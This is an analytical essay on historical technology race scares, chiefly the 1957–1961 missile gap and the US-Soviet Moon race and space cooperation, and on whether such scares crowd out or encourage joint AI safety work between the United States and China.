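# Past technology race scares and what they teach about AI safety cooperation between rivals

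## What a technology race scare is and how it could displace joint safety work

A technology race scare is a period of public and official alarm that a rival country is about to take a decisive lead in a technology. The United States had one over Soviet missiles in the late 1950s and another over Japanese computers and chips in the 1980s, and many American politicians now speak of Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way. A scare can affect safety because a dangerous technology rarely endangers only the country that builds it. Rival states therefore sometimes undertake a joint safety effort, meaning they work together to reduce a danger they both face by sharing accident data, writing common standards, opening warning channels or agreeing on limits.

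On November 19, 2026, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, a US rule took effect that requires a license for advanced AI chips bound for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In September, the two governments had already agreed to hold a dialogue about AI and to set up an incident channel for warning each other of dangerous events (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the White House's current name for AI in general. The two governments were competing and talking at the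 same time, and it is not obvious whether the competition was hindering the talks or causing them.

### Race, race narrative and race scare

People use the word "race" loosely for three things that can exist without one another. In a race, two countries each try to reach a technology first, and each would behave differently if the other stopped. A race narrative is a claim, true or not, that two countries are competing in this way and that the loser will suffer badly. A race scare is a period, usually temporary, when many people come to believe that the other side is about to pull decisively ahead.

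A politician can describe AI as a race without warning that their country is losing it. In September 2026, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins," but he also said that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way (*Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026). By contrast, Andrew Yang, then a Democratic presidential candidate, told a debate audience in 2019 that the country was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now."

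Pascal and Hwang (2019) criticized Yang's line in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*. They asked what the two countries were racing toward, since machine learning is a collection of methods with uses from recognizing objects to composing music, and nobody had defined "winning" it. Anyone who describes AI as a race still needs to answer that question. Their other arguments are weaker. They forecast that AI would improve weapons only incrementally for the foreseeable future, which was a weak basis for policy even in 2019. They also called the anxiety over China, like earlier anxieties over Japan and the Soviet Union, a proxy for American insecurity. That may be true, but an insecure country can also have a capable rival, and Pascal and Hwang accepted that China's strengths in AI were real.

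Others have also noticed the resemblance to the Japanese episode. Frey (2025), in *How America outcompeted Japan*, recalls the best-seller *Japan as Number One*, a television documentary called "Losing the War to Japan," and a Silicon Valley that seemed to be finished after American firms left the memory chip market. Time's *Battle for The Future*, from those years, quotes an industry chairman saying that "The Japanese are eating their way up the electronics food chain," and reports a presidential panel's warning that Japan had filed more than 2,000 superconductor patents and begun work on motors while American projects were still on paper. A scare usually contains some true information, and any error tends to be in the forecast drawn from it. Facts like these can all be correct without settling whether the technology will matter or who will profit from it.

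A scare can also start the race that people feared. Suppose that two countries, Northland and Southland, each have two experimental sensors for finding submarines and no plans for more. Northland's intelligence service photographs a large new building on Southland's coast and reports that it is a sensor factory, when it is actually a cannery. Northland's newspapers print the report, and its parliament votes to fund fifty sensors. Southland's admirals read about the vote, conclude that their submarines will soon have nowhere to hide, and order fifty sensors of their own. Three years later, Northland's analysts count Southland's sensors and find that the warning was right. But the warning was false when they gave it and became true because their own parliament acted on it, so any judgment about whether a fear was well founded must be tied to a specific date.

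### Techno-nationalism

Scares find a ready audience because many people already believe that a nation's security and standing depend on its own firms and laboratories leading in key technologies. This view is now commonly called techno-nationalism. Robert Reich, an American political economist and later labor secretary, used the term more narrowly in a 1987 essay in *The Atlantic* to mean the urge to keep American breakthroughs out of foreign, especially Japanese, hands.

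Reich criticized the idea. In the Los Angeles Times' *A Plea to Revamp National Psyche*, he said the firms seeking protection from Japanese competition were already buying from Japan. American carmakers got their advanced electronics and robotics from Japanese suppliers, Texas Instruments made its most advanced chips in Japan, and IBM was setting up a research facility in Tokyo. Protection let such a firm become the only intermediary between the Japanese product and the American customer, and collect a margin. In *The Quiet Path to Technological Preeminence*, Reich (1989) wanted Washington to rely less on ambitious research projects and to bring new technologies to market faster, wherever in the world they came from.

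In *The Shock of the Old* (2008), the historian David Edgerton disputes the techno-nationalist assumption that nations are the units that invent and use technology, and that the ones that invent most do best. He writes that economists knew by the 1960s that national growth rates did not rise with national spending on research and development. Italy overtook Britain in output per head in the 1980s while spending much less on research. Spain was among Europe's fastest-growing economies in the 1980s and 1990s while spending less than 1 percent of its national income on research. The Soviet Union spent 2.9 percent in the late 1960s, the same share as the United States, and soon employed more research scientists and engineers than any other country. Yet it has a reputation for having given modern industry practically nothing new, though Edgerton adds that this may be unfair.

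Edgerton's explanation is that countries mostly use technology from elsewhere. Germans invented the motor car with an internal-combustion engine, but by 1914 the United States dominated its production. The Wright brothers flew in the United States in 1903, but by 1914 Britain, France and Germany all had much larger air fleets. Edgerton also notices a habit, the opposite of national boasting, of crediting another nation with extraordinary technical powers that one's own lacks. This habit makes a public easy to frighten. The British credited Germany with such powers, then the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Japan.

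Edgerton grants one exception, the United States after the Second World War, which led the world in both production and research, so its own inventions may have driven its growth. Part of his pattern also comes from catching up. Poor countries grow fast by copying while spending little on research, which would mask any benefit from national research. Most importantly, his evidence is about income, and a country can grow rich on other people's inventions but still be vulnerable to a neighbor that got a weapon two years sooner. His argument is therefore stronger against the fear of Japanese chips than against the fear of Soviet missiles.

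It also depends on technology crossing borders. Export controls aim to limit that movement by forbidding or licensing the sale of listed goods, software or services to foreign buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) justifies the November chip rule by saying that foreign data centers had opened a way around the limits on physical shipments. To the extent that such controls work, a technology's origin matters more, so techno-nationalists make their premise truer by acting on it. Edgerton's *The Contradictions of Techno-Nationalism and Techno-Globalism* (2007) classed techno-nationalism as an ideology, distinct from policy, but governments have since turned much of it into policy. *Managing technological sovereignty*, a review of research on the chip industry, found that studies since 2018 overwhelmingly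 name techno-nationalism as the main driver of national strategies.

### Four ways to lose a joint effort

Crowding out happens when a race narrative blocks, delays or narrows a joint safety effort that would otherwise have gone ahead. This could happen in at least four ways. Officials may refuse contact, legislators may forbid it, secrecy rules may prevent data sharing, or money and attention may go elsewhere.

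The quickest way a race scare can displace joint safety work is by leading a government to refuse it. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that two days after his September summit with Xi, Trump told reporters he would rather not "integrate" American and Chinese work on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. A government that thinks it is behind can refuse on the grounds that an agreement would freeze its rival's lead. The race narrative can therefore be used to justify refusal whether a government believes it is ahead or behind. But Trump was talking about pooling the technology, and his government had agreed to the incident channel that same month. A government can refuse to share its AI technology and still share information about accidents.

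Legislators can pass laws that prevent officials from holding talks they want to hold. A statute is harder to reverse than an official's refusal to meet, because it stands until a majority repeals it, which may be long after the alarm has passed. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 senators were pressing bills that would let Congress review licenses for selling advanced AI chips to China. The bills would not ban safety work, but they show how a scare can move a decision from the executive, which negotiates with the rival, to Congress, which does not.

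Secrecy rules can stop researchers from cooperating even when their governments approve. Two laboratories cannot compare test results if the law forbids one of them to send the data. The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have placed export controls on certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Such controls can apply to a researcher sending a model abroad for safety testing as well as to a company selling it. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the department then formally removed the weights category in the same regulation that tightened access to chips. A government can therefore tighten restrictions on hardware while loosening restrictions on what researchers may exchange.

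Governments can also keep technology secret from allies. In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States and Japan had a Joint High-Level Committee on Science and Technology. American decision-makers gave it a private-sector advisory panel to limit which American advances Japan received, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020). They worried that Japan would exploit the technology at American expense or let other countries steal it.

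Joint safety work can lapse without anyone refusing it, when money and attention drift elsewhere. The Shenzhen meeting lasted an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump's opening remarks covered the Strait of Hormuz, Iran, the trade balance and American farmers, and that a consultant at the summit said farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls. Pascal and Hwang had complained in 2019 that uses of AI for common problems such as disaster response lagged behind commercial and military ones. This kind of loss is the hardest to establish afterward, because an unstaffed working group leaves much less of a record than a speech refusing cooperation or a statute banning it, and the group may have gone unstaffed for reasons unrelated to the rival.

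### When fear brings rivals to the table

Fear of a rival can also encourage cooperation on safety. A government has little reason to ask for a warning line to a country that owns nothing dangerous. If it comes to believe that its rival is close to a powerful technology, and perhaps careless with it, then information about the rival's accidents and intentions becomes worth making concessions for, and limits that bind both sides may be too. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was among the bodies warning of China's progress in 2019, and Pascal and Hwang note that it also saw value in official talks with China and Russia on AI safety and on AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

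The Carnegie Endowment dates most of the current framework for US-Japanese scientific cooperation to the height of the two countries' rivalry. The same period produced both a panel for holding knowledge back and the committee that panel advised. Judged by the number of agreements, this was a success for cooperation, but it might not look like one judged by what was shared under them. The same caution applies to Shenzhen, because agreeing to talk is much easier than agreeing to share data or accept inspection. Xi called for coordination there, while Trump, according to Euronews's *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

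If scares crowd out joint work, proposals for it should be dropped or scaled back as alarm rises and revived as it fades. If fear brings rivals together, proposals should cluster when alarm is highest. Both effects could occur in one episode. For example, presidents might become more willing to meet while laboratories lose permission to exchange anything.

### Questions for each case

Five questions make it possible to compare episodes as different as a missile program and a computer project:

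1. What did officials and the public believe about the rival, and when?
2. What was true at that date, and how much of it could they have known?
3. What did the government do about it, in money, laws, controls or new institutions?
4. What joint work was on offer, who had proposed it, and how definite was the proposal?
5. What became of that work: did it go ahead, shrink, stall or die, and for what stated reason?

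The answers to the first three questions show whether there was an overreaction, meaning a policy whose size or form rested on a belief about the rival that evidence available then or later showed to be wrong. A large response is not necessarily an overreaction. The last two questions help avoid blaming a scare for the absence of cooperation that nobody had offered. Even a real offer may have failed for other reasons, such as a war elsewhere, a dispute over money, or a lack of verification (the means by which one state checks what another is doing or whether it keeps an agreement).

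Half a dozen episodes are too few to show what causes what, because they differ in too many ways. They differ in whether the rival was an enemy or an ally, whether the technology was a weapon or a product, whether both sides could see the danger, and whether anyone could check compliance. Those four features alone make sixteen combinations, which is more than the number of well-documented scares. The episodes are also not independent, since the officials in one had often lived through the last. And historians pick the famous ones, so the comparison rarely includes alarms that faded in a month or proposals that a ministry dropped before writing them down.

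Individual cases can still test some claims. One joint effort that survived the height of a scare is enough to refute the claim that scares always destroy cooperation. If an official's memorandum rejects a proposal for joint work and gives the rival's lead as the reason, that is direct evidence that the scare displaced joint work in that instance, and better evidence than any correlation across six episodes. Formal race models and survey experiments can vary one feature while holding the rest fixed, which is impossible with historical cases, but the players in them are not governments.

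## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

On August 26, 1957, the Soviet news agency TASS announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, on October 4 and a second, heavier one on November 3. The United States did not fly an ICBM over its full range until November 28, 1958, so Americans who thought in 1957 that the Soviet Union had taken the lead were right. From this lead, many of them forecast a "missile gap" in which the Soviet Union would, within three or four years, have hundreds of ICBMs ready to fire and the United States only a few dozen. By the middle of 1961 the Soviet Union had four launchers, according to a later CIA count in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

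### From Sputnik to the Gaither report

The best-known warning began as a study of fallout shelters. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the National Security Council ordered several civil defense studies in April 1957. H. Rowan Gaither, who chaired the board of RAND, the Air Force's research contractor, led one of the panels until he fell ill. More than ninety people took part, and they soon moved from shelters to whether American bombers could survive a first strike. They gave the council their report on November 7, four days after the launch of the second Soviet satellite. In *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), which Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production later reprinted, the panel warned that the Soviet Union might be able to attack with ICBMs by 1959, and that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the country's nuclear bombers,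 would then be "almost completely vulnerable under present programs."

The report was secret, but its conclusions soon reached the newspapers. Many saw Eisenhower's refusal to publish it as concealment. Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force who hoped to become president, took up the missile gap as a cause. Lyndon Johnson held hearings on it, and John Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

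### The estimates year by year

American intelligence agencies set out their joint view of the Soviet program in National Intelligence Estimates, where any agency could record a dissent in a footnote. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), which the agencies approved that December, forecast that the Soviet Union would have its first ten missiles in the hands of trained crews between mid-1958 and mid-1959, a hundred about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. The agencies knew of four launches from the new test range, two of which had put satellites into orbit. The Joint Staff's representative thought a true ICBM test program had not yet begun. The others had some reason to expect rapid progress, since Soviet crews had fired at least 300 shorter-range missiles since 1953 with very few apparent failures in flight.

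In August 1958 the agencies pushed their date for the first ten missiles back to 1959 but still thought the Soviet Union could have 500 by 1961 or 1962. They admitted in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1958) that they had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs. They explained in a footnote that they had picked the numbers 100 and 500 arbitrarily, to give some measure of Soviet capacity, and were not estimating how many missiles the Soviet Union wanted. This distinction faded in public discussion. Bird and Bird's collection records that in 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy testified that the Soviet Union might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

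The next major estimate came out in February 1960, two months late, and the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* reproduces its conclusions. The agencies now counted missiles on launchers, a better measure of what the Soviet Union could fire, and judged that the Soviet Union was not running a crash program. They still expected it to have 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, arguing that the Soviet Union sought "decisive military superiority."

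That summer the agencies reviewed all their evidence again. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* reports that they could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test ranges. Even so, they disagreed more widely than before. The CIA memorandum *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records that the CIA had expected 150 launchers by mid-1961, the Army and Navy 50, and the Air Force 200. In June 1961 most agencies lowered their estimates to between 50 and 100. On September 21 they lowered them again, to between 10 and 25, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

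| Date of estimate | CIA or majority, for 1961 | Army and Navy, for 1961 | Air Force, for 1961 | CIA or majority, for mid-1963 | Air Force, for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | about 140 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
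| Later CIA count | 4 | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

The February 1960 forecast was too high by a factor of at least 35, even though it was for a date less than a year and a half away.

### Why the numbers were too high

The method came from an earlier scare about bombers. According to journalist Fred Kaplan's chapter in Bird and Bird's collection, American attachés counted 28 new Bison bombers over Moscow at an air show in July 1955. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. They worked out the factory's floor space from German wartime photographs, assumed two shifts of workers and a future second factory, and estimated that the Soviet Union would have about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. They also believed that it needed about 500 to destroy its American targets, which seemed to confirm the estimate. CIA economists then studied the planes' tail numbers. They found numbers ending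 in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24 but none ending in 15 to 19, which meant that the factory built bombers in batches of five rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed.

The bomber forecast was discredited just as the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence kept the forecast's figure of 500 and applied it to missiles. The estimates twice describe the number as arbitrary, which gives Kaplan's account some support.

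By the summer of 1958, the number of observed Soviet ICBM tests conflicted with the forecast of a hundred Soviet missiles by 1959 or 1960. The CIA had counted only six tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, told CIA director Allen Dulles that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready. Lanphier concluded that Dulles's staff had missed some tests, but an interagency committee searched for them and found none. The CIA took more than a year to accept the other possibility, that the forecast was wrong. In August 1959, an outside panel that had expected a total of 30 to 40 tests by then learned of 25, and it called the Soviet pace "deliberate."

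Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, tried to keep the forecast credible. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles," and that June a CIA paper treated the claim as fact. The bluff let him threaten the United States without paying for the missiles, but it also gave American advocates of a larger force their best evidence.

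Those advocates stood to gain from a large Soviet force, which would justify a large American one and bring money to the Air Force and contracts to Convair. Lanphier had once been Symington's assistant, and the two went together to take Lanphier's complaint to Dulles. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for funds, so a small Soviet force suited them, and Kaplan writes that this was one reason few people took their low figures seriously. Those figures turned out to be the closest to the truth, so knowing which agency stood to gain from an estimate was little help in deciding whether to believe it.

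Secrecy kept the doubts from spreading. Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and he had seen photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956. He felt safe in resisting the alarm, but he would not tell Symington about the plane. RAND's analysts stopped receiving the national estimates after 1958, the year the forecasts peaked, and then relied on the Air Force's figures. They tested their conclusions against attacks by as few as 150 missiles and thought this was cautious, unaware that some agencies expected only 50. Publishing the U-2 evidence would have weakened the alarm but not settled the matter, because the planes had not photographed most of the places where missiles might be.

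### How Corona settled it

American analysts could lower their estimate of Soviet missiles only with broad photographic coverage, because a picture of an empty forest didn't rule out missiles elsewhere. Corona, a secret satellite that sent its film back to earth in capsules, provided that coverage. Its first successful camera flight, in August 1960, brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined, although with less detail. In December another flight photographed an ICBM site.

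As of the June 1961 estimate, analysts still could not tell whether they had found so few sites because their coverage was poor or because few existed. Photographs taken that summer resolved most of the doubt by showing that real launch sites closely resembled the test ranges. Analysts then knew what to look for and could rule out suspected sites. By September they believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, had already told them in the spring that the gap was a hoax, but they did not lower the estimate on his word alone.

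Corona satellites let the United States verify Soviet missile deployments without Soviet consent. This worked because ICBM sites of that period were large, fixed and slow to build. A satellite could not have counted warheads in a warehouse or detected a small underground nuclear explosion.

### Why the building went on

The American build-up continued even after the missile gap was found not to exist. Kennedy had won the presidency on a promise to close the gap and had asked Congress for more missiles in the spring of 1961, months before the September estimate. Thomas Power, the general commanding SAC, wanted as many as 10,000 Minutemen, a new ICBM that crews could keep ready in underground silos. The administration eventually settled on 1,000, and 41 submarines carrying Polaris missiles.

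One argument for these weapons did not depend on the missile count. Albert Wohlstetter of RAND had argued in "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (1959) that the number of missiles on each side mattered less than the number of American weapons that would survive a surprise attack. Silos and submarines were a sensible way to help weapons survive, and they gave a president less reason to fire early. Wohlstetter's argument supported protecting the force more than it supported its size.

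The Soviet Union was also going to build more missiles. In the September estimate, the agencies attributed the small size of the Soviet force to a decision in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the first, cumbersome ICBMs while developing a better one. They expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and a later document from the Office of the Historian lists 105 to 120 in operation on October 1 of that year. By then American planners were preparing for a real Soviet force, though one far smaller than forecast in the estimates that had caused the scare.

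### Ellsberg, Szilard and the mistaken race

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked at RAND during the scare. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* draws on Ellsberg's memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*. Ellsberg and a young colleague declined to join RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live to collect from it. In 1961, he learned that the Soviet Union had "exactly four ICBMs" against about forty American ones. He wrote that this "virtually demolished" the premise that the Soviets were pursuing world conquest as Hitler had.

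The evidence did not fully support that conclusion about Soviet aims. The same September estimate put the number of Soviet medium-range missile launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe. Khrushchev had decided against a crash program to build missiles that could reach the United States, but he had been building a large force against its allies.

Belfield writes that the Soviets "decided against an ICBM build-up in 1958," but it is more accurate to say that they postponed one. He also suggests that the scare brought ICBMs forward by about five years. This is hard to reconcile with the dates, since Eisenhower had given the American ICBM top priority in 1955 and the first unit was in service in 1959. The scare probably did more to increase the number of missiles than to hasten the first ones. Belfield is still right on the broader point that able people with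 secret information devoted themselves to racing a rival that was moving far more slowly than they thought.

Belfield's other case is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard helped write Albert Einstein's letter of August 1939 urging Franklin Roosevelt to act, and fear of a German bomb drove many of the scientists who then built the American one. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a comparable effort, partly because its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years and partly because other weapons needed the materials and workers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* concedes that the American project's scientists were "surely right" to push ahead in 1942, given what they knew. Their later choices are harder to defend on those grounds, because here too the work continued after the belief that had justified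 it was gone. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had abandoned the attempt, yet Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving the project for that reason.

### Costs and benefits

The missile build-up was an overreaction to the extent that its size was based on the false count. Bird and Bird report that the Soviet successes of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. The build-up brought danger as well as expense. The Bulletin notes that a president has only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack. Ballistic missiles would have created that problem eventually, but larger forces made a mistake more destructive.

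The alarm also led to useful institutions and education funding. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to pursue projects that did not fit any one military service. In September Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which put close to a billion dollars over four years into student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. NASA, the civilian space agency that later ran Apollo, opened in October.

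These gains owed more to Sputnik than to the missile gap. The satellite was a real achievement, and even with an accurate count of Soviet launchers, the government would have had reason to fund laboratories and scholarships in response. It would have had much less reason to order missiles to counter a force that did not exist. In practice the two responses were hard to separate, because Congress voted for both in the same mood. Supporters of federal aid to education had failed for years before they could present it as defense.

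### The Geneva talks

The two governments began serious technical talks on nuclear weapons at the height of the scare. In July and August 1958, scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva to work out whether a ban on nuclear tests could be policed. They agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, with inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They judged that it could detect and identify explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. On August 19, two days before the scientists finished, American intelligence agencies approved the forecast of 500 missiles, which they based on the assumption that there would be no international arms control agreement through 1966.

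Eisenhower responded to the experts' report by offering to suspend testing for a year once negotiations opened on October 31. The Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November and then stopped. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union carried out no more test explosions until September 1, 1961. This informal moratorium lasted through nearly the whole scare, until three weeks before the estimate that ended the scare.

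Sputnik may have helped the talks. In November 1957 Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of MIT, as his science adviser and brought a committee of scientists into the White House. These advisers could challenge the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission on technical questions, and they favored the experts' meeting.

A second conference, on preventing surprise attack, opened in Geneva in November 1958 and ended in December without agreement. William Foster, who had helped raise the alarm as codirector of the Gaither panel, led the American delegation. The Western delegates wanted to discuss how to inspect missiles and bombers, while the Soviet delegates wanted to discuss reducing forces in Europe and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany. They never settled on an agenda. Khrushchev also had a strong motive to refuse inspections, because inspectors at missile sites would have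 exposed his bluff. The evidence for the bluff doesn't show, however, that this motive decided the Soviet position.

The test-ban negotiators struggled mainly with inspection. In January 1959 the Americans presented data from recent underground explosions suggesting that the experts had been too optimistic about telling small tests from earthquakes. A RAND physicist then calculated that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans wanted an excuse to back out. Later, the West asked for about twenty site visits a year and Moscow offered three. These disputes came from uncertain seismology and the Soviet fear that inspectors would spy, and both problems would have existed without a missile gap.

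By the spring of 1960 the negotiators were close to a treaty banning larger nuclear tests, and they hoped that a summit in Paris would settle the rest. On May 1 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2, and the summit collapsed. Two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, write in Bird and Bird's collection that the missile-gap controversy "led directly" to the flight, whose targets included suspected ICBM sites. Eisenhower had earlier suspended such flights for sixteen months, partly to protect the chances of arms control, but resumed them as pressure grew at home to find the missiles. The scare therefore damaged the talks indirectly, by leading to a flight meant to help check whether the scare was justified.

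The negotiators still went back to work in Geneva, though they remained divided over inspections, and the moratorium held for another sixteen months. The 1963 test ban avoided the inspection problem by leaving underground tests legal. ARPA, which was created in response to the scare, had meanwhile begun funding research on detecting those tests, the problem that had held up the treaty.

When Khrushchev resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, his government cited the Berlin crisis and France's nuclear tests. He also knew that he had only a handful of ICBMs while Kennedy was ordering hundreds. The American buildup, begun to close a Soviet lead that did not exist, had created a real American lead, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to race that it had not had in 1957.

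## The Moon race and US-Soviet space cooperation, 1961 to 1975

On May 25, 1961, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home by the end of the decade. Less than two weeks later he met Khrushchev in Vienna and twice suggested that the two countries go together, according to The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*. Khrushchev answered that disarmament had to come first, and the US government kept the exchange secret until 1963. Over the next fourteen years the two countries kept competing and kept offering to cooperate, and often the same people did both.

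### A race for prestige

Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space on April 12, 1961. Kennedy sent Khrushchev a telegram the same day, hoping that in space "our nations can work together," as the National Security Archive's *US-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space, Part 1* (2021) records. The following week, an invasion of Cuba by CIA-trained exiles failed at the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy then asked his advisers for a space program that promised dramatic results and that the United States could win.

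*Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* (Barnhart 2022) calls the Moon race a prestige race. A state in an arms race buys whatever offsets its rival's weapons and may be content with parity, whereas a state in a prestige race buys whatever will persuade onlookers that it leads. Barnhart defines prestige by what everyone thinks everyone else thinks, so an achievement earns it only if others cannot easily match it, the whole world notices it and a layman understands it. Scientific satellites did not meet these conditions, and Kennedy complained to his advisers that the United States had put up two or three times as many satellites as the Soviet Union, yet nobody believed the country was ahead. He said he would have chosen desalting the ocean if that had been as dramatic.

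The best evidence for this account is a tape of a November 1962 White House meeting in which Kennedy told NASA administrator James Webb, "I'm not that interested in space." According to The Space Review's *Murdering Apollo*, he said he backed the lunar program because the Soviet Union had made space a test of the two systems. Barnhart writes that the effort took more than 4 percent of the federal budget at its height.

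Barnhart's article covers Washington's motives but not Moscow's, and it gives little attention to the military complication that a rocket able to lift a capsule could also lift a warhead. Soviet officers worried about exposing their missiles, and Kennedy defended Apollo in July 1963 as a demonstration of "the capacity to dominate space." Prestige explains the American choice of the Moon better than it explains the Soviet refusal to share hardware.

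The pursuit of prestige helps explain which kinds of cooperation were easy. Each country was paying to show that it led the other, and a joint landing would have made them both first. Sharing weather data made no headlines, so a government could do it without hurting its standing. But an offer to cooperate could earn prestige even if the other side refused it, so each government had a reason to dismiss the other's offers as propaganda.

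### The Dryden-Blagonravov agreement

Khrushchev reopened the subject in February 1962, when he congratulated Kennedy on John Glenn's orbital flight and suggested that the two countries pool their efforts. According to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 129*, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, urged NASA to "go a little out of their way to find good projects" because Washington would gain politically from appearing willing to cooperate. In March, Kennedy sent Khrushchev a list of proposals that included weather satellites, tracking stations and space medicine.

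Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, negotiated with Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership*, a web edition of NASA's official history, describes how they kept the talks going. When Blagonravov brought up American nuclear tests and spy satellites, Dryden replied that he had authority only over technical matters, and Blagonravov let the subject drop. In May, Dryden asked the State Department whether Kennedy wanted real cooperation or propaganda, since he would negotiate differently for each. An official assured him that Kennedy would go as far as the Soviets would.

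On June 8, 1962, after twelve days in Geneva, American and Soviet negotiators agreed on three projects. The two countries would coordinate launches of weather satellites and exchange the data, and do the same with satellites that mapped the Earth's magnetic field. They would also bounce radio signals off Echo II, a large metal-coated balloon that NASA planned to put into orbit. Each country would fly its own equipment and trade results, so neither had to show the other its rockets.

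The Cuban missile crisis delayed the agreement by only a few weeks. The head of the Soviet Academy confirmed the agreement in a letter dated October 18, the week before Kennedy revealed the missiles, and the head of NASA did so in one dated October 30, just after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them. Kennedy halted further action until the two countries had settled the crisis, and they announced the agreement on December 5.

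Carrying out the agreement was harder. On January 31, 1964, NASA reported to President Lyndon Johnson that the Soviet Academy had missed the deadlines on most of the agreed items, though it had observed Echo II through telescopes and seemed likely to go ahead with the radio tests. The previous June, Soviet scientists had exchanged measurements of micrometeoroids, the dust grains that can puncture a spacecraft, from their flight to Mars and an American flight to Venus. But they would not describe their instruments, so the Americans could not interpret the Soviet measurements. Secrecy thus deprived both programs of information that had almost no military value and would have helped protect their crews.

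### Kennedy's joint expedition

After touring Soviet observatories in the summer of 1963, the British astronomer Bernard Lovell reported that the Soviet Academy of Sciences favored exploring the Moon with robots. Its president, Mstislav Keldysh, had told him that this was because it could not yet protect cosmonauts from solar outbursts or land enough material for a useful and reasonably safe expedition. Some Americans took this to mean that the Soviet Union had left the race. When reporters asked Kennedy whether Apollo would continue, he said that it should, and that the prediction "might be wrong a year from now."

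Two months later, on September 20, Kennedy asked the United Nations General Assembly why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition" and proposed a joint expedition. Arthur Schlesinger, who was drafting the speech, had added the idea because he wanted something dramatic to offer Moscow. He later recalled thinking "what the hell," having forgotten that Kennedy had made the same suggestion in Vienna. But Kennedy had a serious purpose. The two countries had just signed the test ban treaty, and the historian John Logsdon, cited in The Space Review, argues that cooperation on the Moon was to be the next step. An aide said a joint program would also save money, but admitted not knowing how much this had mattered to Kennedy.

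Kennedy expected opposition within his own government. Before the speech, he wanted to know whether Webb had enough control over NASA to stop its staff from undermining the proposal, according to Apollo Explorer. There were also engineering reasons for doubt that had nothing to do with rivalry. Three days before the speech, Robert Gilruth, who ran the center responsible for crewed flight, said he trembled at the problems of joining American and Soviet equipment, since joining parts from different American contractors was hard enough. Alton Frye, an analyst at RAND, thought that truly combining the hardware would delay a landing until well into the 1970s and cost more.

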